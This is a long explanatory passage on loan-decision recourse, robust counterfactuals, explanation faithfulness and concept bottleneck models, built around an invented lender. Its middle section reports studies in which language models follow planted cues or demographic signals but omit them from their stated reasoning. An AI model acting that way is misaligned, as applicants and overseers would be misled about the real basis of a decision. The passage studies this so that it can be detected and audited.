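The first term, θ·x′, is the score from the trained weights θ, and t is the threshold. The square root is a safety margin that depends on ε and H. The tolerance ε sets how much worse than the best model another model can be and still count as equally good, and H describes how quickly the training loss rises as the weights change. If the data don't determine some weights well, equally good models can differ widely in those weights, so the margin is large for a record that relies on them. The whole left-hand side is the lowest score that any model in the (approximate) set of equally good models would give x′.

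In a simplified version for the invented lender, suppose equally good formulas have weights between 0.45 and 0.55 on income and between 0.7 and 0.9 on debt. The worst combination for the applicant is 0.45 on income and 0.9 on debt. With her present income, she would have to repay about €12,200 to pass under that formula, compared with €10,000 under the current one.

Turbal and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks. They generated near-equivalent models by retraining with new random seeds, making random changes to a trained network, and making small adversarial changes to its weights. They counted a recommendation as robust only if it led to approval under every model in the group. The table gives results for credit applications published by FICO. Each distance combines the changes to all features after rescaling, so only the relative sizes of the distances matter.

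| Method | Robust to retraining | Distance | Robust to adversarial weight changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 5.06 |
| Interval Abstractions | 100% | 4.00 | 96% | 5.70 |
| T:Rex | 83% | 3.12 | 0% | 2.77 |

The other two methods also aim at robustness, and the researchers tuned all three for it. On German credit data, all three were robust at least 96% of the time in every test, so how fragile the advice is depends heavily on the data. On a diabetes dataset, 86% of the recommendations from a fourth method, ROAR, stayed valid after retraining, but only 31% did after adversarial weight changes. For ElliCE, 98% stayed valid in both tests, but its recommendations in the adversarial test required larger changes, with a distance of 3.22 compared with 1.86 for ROAR.

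Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, guaranteeing recourse across a larger set of models always requires a larger change. An applicant who would have needed to repay only €10,000 repays €12,200 in case the lender retrains its model. Some people won't be able to afford to follow the safer advice.

The guarantee also holds only if the threshold stays the same, so it would not have helped the applicant whose lender raised it to 1.2. For neural networks, the guarantee covers only changes to the last layer of weights, so for r it would cover a refit of the 192 weights but not a newly pretrained network.

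A lender could deal with much of this more simply by promising to apply the old formula and threshold to anyone who follows its advice within, say, six months. The lender would then bear the risk of its own changes. It might not always be able to keep this promise, partly because of other customers' rights.

### When other people delete their data

Former customers may ask the lender to erase their histories and remove their influence from the model. If the lender does so by refitting the formula without them, the weights will change. Suppose the weight on income falls from 0.5 to 0.48. The applicant who repaid €10,000 now scores 1.44 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.94, and the lender refuses her because of other people's requests.

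A standard approximation shows how much one deletion matters. Removing person i from n training records changes the score of a record x′ by about

(1/n) x′ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

where H again measures curvature, this time of the average loss, and gᵢ measures how strongly that person's record pulled on the weights. With a million records the change is usually tiny. But a recommendation that leaves someone exactly on the threshold has no margin, so even a tiny change in the wrong direction invalidates it. A little extra repayment would help, because each additional €100 adds 0.008 to the score. That is probably plenty against one deletion at a large lender. It may not be enough if the lender has few records, if many people leave at once, or if those who leave were unusual customers with a strong influence on the formula.

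ElliCE's margin protects the applicant if the refitted model is still in the set it covers, but nothing guarantees this after many deletions. The lender also can't keep its promise to apply the old formula while fully honouring former customers' requests to remove their influence, because it learned the old weights partly from their data. Setting the required change a little higher from the start avoids some of these conflicts but requires more of the applicant.

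### Getting the loan and being able to repay it

So far, recourse has counted as successful if the applicant is approved. Suppose she borrows €10,000 privately from her brother and uses it to pay off a bank loan. Her recorded debt falls to €5,000 and the lender approves her, although she owes as much as before. She may then default, which would hurt the lender and quite possibly hurt her more.

König and colleagues separate the two aims in their formulas. Ordinary causal recourse looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

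P(L̂(Xᵖ) = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t

whereas improvement-focused recourse requires

P(Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t

Xᵖ is her record after the action, L̂ is the model's decision, and Lᵖ is whether she is then actually qualified, which for a loan means she would repay. do(a) means she carries out the action, rather than already having the resulting features.

The difference also affects whether the advice keeps working. König and colleagues imagine a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The degree helps cause people to be qualified because it teaches them to program. The activity is an effect of being qualified, and anyone can fake it with a tool that makes automatic daily contributions. If the company advises rejected applicants to increase their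 activity, many will do so without becoming better programmers. The next model, trained on data that include them, will give activity little weight and reject them again.

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it still works after the model has learned from the people who followed it. In one experiment with college admissions data, they refitted the model on a mixture of old data and data from people who had acted on its advice. The acceptance rate of those people fell by nearly 80% if the advice came from counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse, but did not change if it came from improvement-focused recourse. The applicants were simulated, and the researchers had set the costs so that acting on effects rather than causes was more attractive. The result therefore shows how badly such advice can fail, but can't be used to estimate how often it fails in practice.

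Advice to change a cause is safer but can also fail. In another example from the same paper, the model accepts people with a degree because 55% of them are qualified. The people it rejects have no degree and tend to lack another quality, autonomy, which the model has no direct data on. If they all get degrees, only about 18% of them will be qualified. Once these people make up a fifth of the data, only about 43% of people with degrees are qualified, and a new model trained on that data rejects everyone with a degree, including those who already had one and never asked for advice.

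König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes remains valid under some further conditions, which many simple causal models satisfy. So they tell organisations to recommend only actions that improve a person's qualifications.

For a learned term like r, following this rule probably means giving no advice. Much of what a network finds in transaction text will be an effect of someone's financial situation, such as a late-payment fee or a payment to a short-term lender. Telling her to use cash for the payments that lower r would be like telling her to fake activity on GitHub. The lender might instead recommend a change to her finances and predict the resulting transactions, but it would need a causal model of her bank account to make that prediction.

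### Who chooses the advice?

According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), counterfactuals appeal to organisations because they are easy to understand and seem to fit the GDPR. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that this enthusiasm is misplaced when it puts advice ahead of explanation.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan, mainly because he is close to retirement. The nearest counterfactual is that he would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger. He can't act on that, so a system built for recourse would instead show him that he needs $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. This explanation is also true, and he could in principle act on it, but it leaves out the main reason for the refusal, which he might have been able to challenge as age discrimination. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh adopt Barocas,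 Selbst and Raghavan's idea that an explanation should give the principal reasons, meaning the factors that counted most against the person.

The advice also implies that the problem is his responsibility to solve. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare the bank to a landlord who ignored the fire regulations and, after his building burned quickly as a result, told his tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned fewer books.

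One reply is that the bank can provide both the reasons and the advice. US law requires a notice giving the principal reasons for a refusal, and Ustun and colleagues propose adding a flipset to it. The man would then learn that his age counted most and what he could do about the other factors. This answers the objection if the bank is honest about the principal reasons. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh claim only that understanding should come first, so they could probably accept such a notice if the advice didn't crowd out the reasons.

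Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object to what recourse methods assume about people's lives. A method may treat a second degree as equally hard to get for someone with savings and for someone with three children, or treat a large debt as something a person can clear at will. Advice to cut "non-essential" spending may mean giving up donations to a church. The last example is easy to imagine with a lender that reads transaction text. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan raise a related problem, which Plečko and colleagues cite: an action can affect other characteristics that matter to the decision, and advice that ignores this may require too much or fail. Causal recourse is a direct response to that problem. It is harder to account for how difficult a change is for a particular person, because the lender doesn't know, though a flipset at least lets her reject the options that don't suit her.

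Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's most serious objection is that a complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, and someone has to choose which one the applicant sees. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. Without lying, a company could search for a counterfactual that conceals a bias, and could even give the applicant and a regulator different explanations of the same decision.

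Some of the methods above limit this freedom. For a linear model, Turbal and colleagues prove that their search has only one solution for a given person and level of robustness, so the lender can't pick among several. But the lender can still choose the distance, and the example with income and debt shows that this choice can change the advice from "earn more" to "repay more". It would help if the lender had to fix and publish its distance, its list of changeable features and its margin before seeing any applicants, much as medical researchers register their analyses in advance. An auditor could then rerun the search and check that the applicant got the answer those rules produce. Letting the applicant choose some of the queries, as Huang and Grote propose, would limit the lender's freedom slightly further.

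Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would prefer explanations that identify the core factors behind a decision, even when nobody can change them. They argue that these explanations also help people plan, by showing which options are closed. That is persuasive for the 65-year-old, but it is less clear how such an explanation helps the applicant whom the lender refuses solely because of r. The core factor is the −0.3, and she can't understand the refusal or do anything about it unless the lender can find out what in her transactions produced that value.

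## Do the reasons a large model gives match the ones it acted on?

A lender that wants to know why an applicant's r is −0.3 can search inside the network, or it can give the transactions to a language model that explains its decisions in English. If the refusal letter then cites payments to a short-term lender, the applicant can dispute that reason, but doing so will get her the loan only if those payments were why the model refused her.

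*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. If the explanation cited a short-term loan, but the model had refused the freelance translator for her irregular income, she might spend weeks proving that she never took the loan. The lender could accept her proof, rerun the case and refuse her again.

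*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured how faithful a model's explanations are to the reasons it acted on. It used activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. More plausible explanations tended to be more faithful, though the sample was small. A plausible explanation is therefore some evidence of the model's actual reasons, but not enough to establish the reasons for a particular refusal.

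### Planting a cue

The most common test of faithfulness gives a model a cue that should not affect its answer, then checks whether the model admits using it. The test usually looks at the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. Ask the question and record the answer and the reasoning.
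2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue pointed to.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. If a cue changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it for 50 of them, the rate is 25%.

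Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion swayed language models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned the cues. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, mentioned cues significantly more often than other models.

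Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put six types of hint into questions from two tests of academic knowledge. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. When further training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

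Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Across 10,276 changed answers, the faithfulness rate was 70%, ranging from 40% to 90% by model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgment may explain much of the difference. Grading the same responses by a second method raised the overall rate to 83%. The figures therefore mean little without the details of the test.

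Comparisons within the study are more informative. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79% of the time and the professor's opinion 54%, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 36%. A lender gives a model a cue very similar to the last one when it shows the model its earlier refusal and asks it to reconsider.

The explanation an applicant reads may also omit things that appear in the model's reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the visible answer for keywords in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the hinted answer. In 55% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts contained such words, and none of the answers did. The keywords included ordinary words like "source" and "evaluation", so the search probably overstates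 how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint. Still, a refusal letter resembles the visible answer more than the reasoning, so a lender that keeps only the letter may be discarding the better evidence.

Bank records pose a further problem, because a model would normally fetch them through a software tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues about a user's preferences, such as their politics. A cue appeared either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers then measured

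unrecorded adoption = F × (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning records a decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, unrecorded adoption is 20%.

Unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher on all 15 models when the cue came through a tool. It was also higher for raw material in 28 of 30 comparisons. A model that infers a pattern from fetched transactions would have both disadvantages, although the size of the effect could differ between preferences and finances. Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between the two channels on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because reasoning about the user's message became less complete.

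### Can a model predict its own decisions?

A model can also explain a refusal with a counterfactual, a change to the case that would have reversed the decision. The lender can easily check this explanation by making the change and running the case again in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models how an input would have to change to reverse their predictions. They used three simple tasks, such as guessing from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. They ran each model on every possible combination of features, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. When asked for any change that would work, the models usually gave one, but it was often far too large. For example, when asked what would bring a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house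 available in 46% of cases. When the models were asked for the smallest change instead, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on the income task. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time.

For the applicant who owes €15,000 and needs to repay €10,000, an answer of the first kind might be to clear the whole debt. An answer of the second kind might be to repay €6,000, after which the lender would refuse her again.

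Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. However, these were older models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between general ability and success. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to identify their key reasons before editing, the explanations became more plausible but less faithful, because the edits were smaller and closer to the passages that human annotators considered important but worked less often.

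A lender can avoid most of this trouble by testing each counterfactual before sending it. A counterfactual that passes is true regardless of how the model produced it, though a smaller or more useful change may exist.

### Decisions that change with a name

Planted cues are artificial, so researchers have also looked for factors that change decisions in realistic applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but when the prompt also described a real company's culture or told the model to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. They also read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision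 had changed with the demographic signal, and none of it acknowledged race or gender.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search and applied it to hiring, lending and university admissions. A language model proposes factors that might matter and writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The software then counts the pairs in which the decision differs. If a factor has no effect, the decision should change in each direction about equally often. The researchers report a factor as an unverbalised bias if the imbalance is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the responses in those pairs.

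In one loan case, two applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, and the stated reason was its debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The rejected applicant would naturally contest the ratio, which was correct. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its responses mentioned religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications that signalled good English by 4.8 points and formally written ones by 4.4, and its responses mostly didn't mention either factor.

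These figures describe groups. The researchers ran each version of an application only once, so the decisions in a single pair could differ by chance. An applicant who found such a difference would need repeated runs to show that the factor had affected the decision on her application. The test also misses some cases, because it counts a factor as cited even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographic details, sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan, and the test would not flag the model even if those details had changed the decision.

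All the race and gender biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women and minorities, but other groups may fare worse. In hiring, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also found an advantage for female and Black candidates, but a penalty for disabled ones. Someone like Kyle Behm, who may have been denied interviews because of his illness, can't rely on a model's stated reasons to show whether that happened.

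### Reading reasons from inside the model

The invented lender's network produces no written reasons for r, so the lender has to look for them in its inputs and internal numbers.

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. For the named facts this is simple arithmetic, and the applicant's debt contributes −1.2. For r, the lender could delete one payment and run the network again. If deleting a late-payment fee raises r from −0.3 to −0.1, the fee gets an attribution of −0.2. But suppose the network subtracts 0.2 if the record contains either or both of two fees. Deleting one changes nothing, so each fee gets an attribution of zero, although together they lower r by 0.2. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that LIME and a related method, SHAP, choose the explanation that best predicts the model's behaviour near the case. Their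 explanations can therefore be tested, but their linear models can miss interactions like the one between the two fees.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a network's internal numbers. In a simple version, researchers average the numbers for two groups of inputs and take the difference between the averages as a direction for the concept. Finding a direction shows that the network registers the concept, but the network may not use it. When Karvonen and Marks neutralised the race and gender directions in the models they studied, the gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points, even where the only sign of race was a college affiliation. This is good evidence that the models had been using those directions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a direction for expertise influenced hiring decisions and differed between demographic groups, but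 hiring rates did not differ significantly. A candidate who learned her position along that direction still wouldn't know whether it had led to her rejection.

Probes can also show when a model reaches its decision. Young describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), in which probes indicated that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing. The text they write after that point cannot have produced the answer.

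A sparse autoencoder, the second network that rewrites internal numbers as a long list of mostly inactive features, suits r especially well because r is a weighted sum. Leaving aside a constant, the autoencoder approximates the representation as z = Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ + e. Here aⱼ is the activity of feature j, dⱼ is its direction, and e is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Therefore

r = Σⱼ aⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·e

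and each feature has an exact share of the score. For the translator, a feature labelled "short-term lending" might contribute −0.22, other features −0.03 and the unexplained remainder −0.05.

The label is the least reliable part of the explanation, because people or other models choose it by looking at what usually activates the feature. If this feature also responds to irregular income, the lender would be giving her a precise figure for a false reason. The lender could check by spreading her income evenly over the year and running the network again. If the −0.22 disappears, the label is wrong in her case.

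Anthropic has tried to produce descriptions directly, using natural language autoencoders. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one module turns a model's internal numbers into text and another reconstructs the numbers from that text. Good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the numbers, but the text may still not give the reason for a decision, so it would need the same check as the label.

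### When written reasons are still useful

Failing to mention a cue does not make an explanation worthless. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues object that cue tests depend on a weakness that is becoming rarer as models improve, and they measure instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Other models saw a decision and guessed the answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

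(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so an improvement from 70% to 80% scores one third. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations scored between 11% and 37%. They also helped slightly more than explanations of the same answer written by other models, which suggests that they contain some real self-knowledge. But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. An average improvement is useful to an auditor, and less comforting to a person whose explanation is one of the misleading ones.

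Written reasoning is probably most trustworthy when the model cannot do the task without it. If a lender asks a model whether an applicant could meet the combined repayments on four loans over three years, the model may need to write out the intermediate sums, and a reviewer can check them. Judging whether someone "seems reliable" requires no such steps. Karvonen and Marks suggest that résumé screening is similar to this second task, because a model can easily find a respectable reason for either decision. Arcuschin and colleagues note that even necessary reasoning can be incomplete, so correct sums don't rule out an unstated factor in the final judgment.

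Developers may be able to improve this match through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write reasoning that is more informative about their output made their behaviour easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. The study did not target lending decisions, so a lender would have to test such a model on its own cases.

### What should the decision maker log?

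A reviewer who can rerun the case does not have to take the stated reasons on trust. For a language model, the lender should keep the full prompt, every document or tool result the model received, the exact model version and its settings, the raw reasoning, the answer, and the letter sent to the applicant. For the network behind r, the lender needs to keep only the inputs and model versions that any rerun requires.

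Suppose the translator's refusal letter blames a payment that the model took for a loan repayment. The reviewer could run three versions of her case 20 times each, with invented results like these:

| Version | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As logged | 18 |
| Payment correctly labelled | 17 |
| Same yearly income in equal monthly amounts | 4 |

The stated reason made little difference, while the irregular income made a large one. Running the unchanged case first matters because language models can give different answers to the same input. The reviewer should also change both factors together. If either factor is enough to cause a refusal, correcting only one leaves the refusal in place and makes that factor look irrelevant. The edits also need checking. Arcuschin and colleagues' quality check discarded 42% of the proposed factors, largely because the edits to the applications also changed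 something else.

Some vendors limit what a lender can log. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which examined vendors' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI returned only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, but some of its models omitted the reasoning by default. A lender can still rerun a case without the reasoning, because that requires only the inputs and the same model. A lender that rents its model should find out how long the vendor will keep that version available, because an appeal heard after the version is retired would test a different model.

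## Can someone correct the reasoning inside a model?

A reviewer who reruns a case may find that the model refused someone for a bad reason. In an ordinary network, the reviewer can't correct that reason, because the −0.3 comes from 192 unnamed numbers and nobody knows which of them should change, or to what. Some researchers therefore build models whose reasoning uses quantities that people can name and change.

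### Deciding from named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a simple recipe for turning almost any neural network into one that decides from named concepts. One part of the model, g, predicts the concepts from the input x. A smaller part, f, makes the decision from those predictions alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Suppose the invented lender replaces its 192 numbers with two concepts, each 0 or 1, for whether an account shows gambling and whether it shows regular saving:

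r = −0.5 × gambling + 0.2 × regular saving

The network marks both as present for the applicant with the paid-off car loan, so her r is still −0.3. But she doesn't gamble; the payments went to a board-game shop called Lucky Dice. A reviewer can set gambling to 0 without changing the rest of the model.

| Correction | r | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 0.2 | Refusal |
| Gambling set to 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Refusal |
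| Debt set to 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.0 | Approval |
| Both | 0.2 | 1.5 | Approval |

The debt matters more for her. Correcting the gambling concept would be enough for the applicant whose named facts add up to 1.2, because it would raise that applicant's score from 0.9 to 1.4.

The design might also improve her legal position in Colorado, where "gambling: yes" looks more like a correctable fact than r does. If the lender stored "83% likely to gamble" instead, she would probably lose that advantage.

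To train such a model, developers need examples that already have concept labels. They can train f on the true labels or on g's predictions, or train both parts together to minimise

error on the decision + λ × error on the concepts

A small λ lets the network distort the concepts to improve its decisions. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 in a model that grades knee x-rays, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate.

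### How much do corrections help?

With better training, corrections helped a lot. The x-ray task was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The bottleneck models' typical error was about 0.42 of a grade, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.44, and correcting just two concepts reduced it to about 0.3. On a second task, recognising 200 species of bird, the bottleneck models were wrong 20–24% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network, and a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts.

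The x-ray task suits this design unusually well because radiologists assign the grade from the same concepts. Nobody has a comparable list of concepts for predicting whether someone will repay a loan.

More recent image models show similar gains. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that classifies an image from a written caption, which a person can edit. Adding one correct concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. But the experimenters took that concept from the image's true class, which a reviewer would not know in advance.

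Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied what people do when they have to find a model's errors themselves. The 705 participants either classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Participants with AI support saw a model's answers, two in ten of which were wrong. Some could also change any of six concepts and watch the answer update.

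On the sparrows, people who used this feature got 86% right, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. On the emails, where the concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone", changing concepts did not affect accuracy. People who could change concepts changed 33% of the wrong ones for sparrows and 22% for emails, and about a third of these people never changed any.

People who chose to use the feature may also have been more careful in general, though those who chose to use it on the emails showed no gain. Bogani and colleagues recommend concepts that are easy to identify. For a lender, that would mean using "payments to betting companies" rather than "financially unreliable."

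### When a concept carries more than its name

A number labelled "gambling" can also carry other information. Suppose the concept can take any value from 0 to 1, and irregular income helps predict default but has no concept of its own. During training, the network may learn to output 0.3 for gambling whenever income is irregular. The freelance translator then loses 0.15 points for gambling, although she has never placed a bet. A reviewer would probably read the 0.3 as mild uncertainty.

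Researchers call this information leakage. An early paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021), found that the learned concepts did not seem to correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) later proposed separate measures for two forms of leakage. A concept can carry extra information about the decision, as in the translator's case, or about another concept, as when the gambling number also indicates whether someone saves.

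Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It rewards each number for containing its concept, but it does not penalise the number for containing anything else. They add a penalty that pushes the model towards

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

which means that once you know the true concept Cⱼ, the number Zⱼ tells you nothing further about the input X.

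They then measured how much could be learned from the models' numbers about relevant factors not covered by any concept. In the table, leakage is the average share of uncertainty about those factors that the numbers remove beyond what the true concepts remove.

| Model | Leakage, object images | Accuracy, object images | Leakage, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
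| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| With a weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| With a strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the object images, the named concepts provided little information about the answer, and the standard bottleneck model was accurate almost entirely because of leakage. The bird results are more encouraging, since even the strong penalty lowered accuracy by only about four points. A lender could run the same comparison on its own model. If accuracy collapses when the leakage is removed, the named concepts were not the real basis of the model's decisions.

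Leaked information can also be irrelevant to the task. In another set of images, the numbers in a standard bottleneck model removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about an object's orientation, which had no bearing on the answer. A lender's "regular saving" number could similarly reveal an applicant's illness, even if it had no effect on repayment.

Restricting each concept to yes or no leaves less room for leakage, but according to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with yes-or-no concepts start out much less accurate. An applicant usually contests only a few concepts, and the paper also reports that these models improve more slowly when someone corrects only a few.

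### When a true correction makes things worse

Lenders are unlikely to list every concept that matters, so they may want to keep an unnamed term as well:

r = −0.5 × gambling + 0.2 × regular saving + u

Koh and colleagues warned that such a side channel would prevent people from cleanly correcting a single concept, because the channel might also encode that concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. On this view, corrections can still work if they leave the extra information intact and if information about each concept stays in that concept's part of the representation.

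*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the author of the defence, proves that this is not enough. It gives cases that come as close as you like to meeting the conditions, but where correcting a concept still does arbitrarily large harm.

Suppose the lender's network always mistakes Lucky Dice for a betting company. The shop's customers repay as well as anyone, so during training u comes to offset the 0.5 they lose for gambling. One customer has named facts worth 0.7 and saves regularly. Her r is −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.2 and her score is 0.9, so she is refused. Assume this is the right decision. A reviewer now corrects gambling to 0 but can't see that u has already made up for the error. Her score rises to 1.4, and she gets a loan she may be unable to repay.

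A correction can do harm even without u. Suppose the network wrongly marks both gambling and saving as present for an applicant with named facts worth 1.4. The errors partly cancel, and the lender approves the application at 1.1. If an auditor corrects only the saving error, the score drops to 0.9 and the lender refuses the application. Correcting both errors gives 1.4. An applicant has no reason to report an error in her favour, so a reviewer who accepts one correction should check the related concepts too.

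Verghese and colleagues measured how often this happens in models with an unnamed part that identify birds from 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They had trained some of the models to do well once every concept was correct, and for those models, 91.2% of the sequences passed through a point at which the average loss was higher than before any correction. They then added a training penalty for each additional correction:

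max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

With the penalty, 51.4% of the sequences still passed through such a point, but the average largest increase in a sequence fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was greater when the chosen concepts explained less of the answer, which is a concern for lending.

### Bottlenecks in language models

Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work, which language models have greatly reduced. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT propose between 208 and 476 concepts for each of four text-classification tasks. Software then labelled the training texts by comparing the learned representation of each text with that of each concept. The resulting models' accuracy was within about half a percentage point of that of ordinary fine-tuned models.

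The method's cleanup step can make concept labels wrong, though, because it sets a concept to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class from the concept. "Overpriced" belongs to negative restaurant reviews, so a favourable review that complains about the price is labelled in training as not mentioning it. A lender that copied this step would label every past customer who repaid as a non-gambler. "Gambling" would then mean something like "gambles and will default", which an applicant could hardly disprove with a bank statement.

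A model needs far more than a short list of concepts to generate text, so Sun and colleagues added an unnamed layer and trained it to contain as little as possible about the named concepts. On one dataset with 14 topics, turning up a topic's concept produced text on that topic 76% of the time with this training, but only 21% without it. Without the training, the unnamed layer was apparently controlling much of what the named concepts were supposed to control.

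Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a language model with over 33,000 named concepts from the start. In their model, Steerling-8B, the numbers that determine the next word are a sum of three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The output is a linear function of h, so the software can calculate each concept's contribution exactly. Concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so the share a person could read and dispute may be much smaller.

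Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Llama 2 7B averaged 48.2% and Llama 3 8B 60.0%, and both used at least twice as much computation in training. In the researchers' scaling experiments, the performance lost by adding concepts did not grow with the size of the model. Lost accuracy is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2020, though nobody has shown the same for credit decisions.

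Other models learn concepts without being given a list of names. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes one that learns them at several layers of the network. Someone has to name the concepts afterwards, and the names may be wrong, as they may be for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Adding a reason

An applicant may have a reason that none of the model's concepts covers. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a challenge succeeds, a contestable system must be able to revise how it makes decisions, which most current AI cannot do. The paper proposes computational argumentation, in which software represents reasons as a graph of arguments that support or attack each other and calculates the verdict from the graph.

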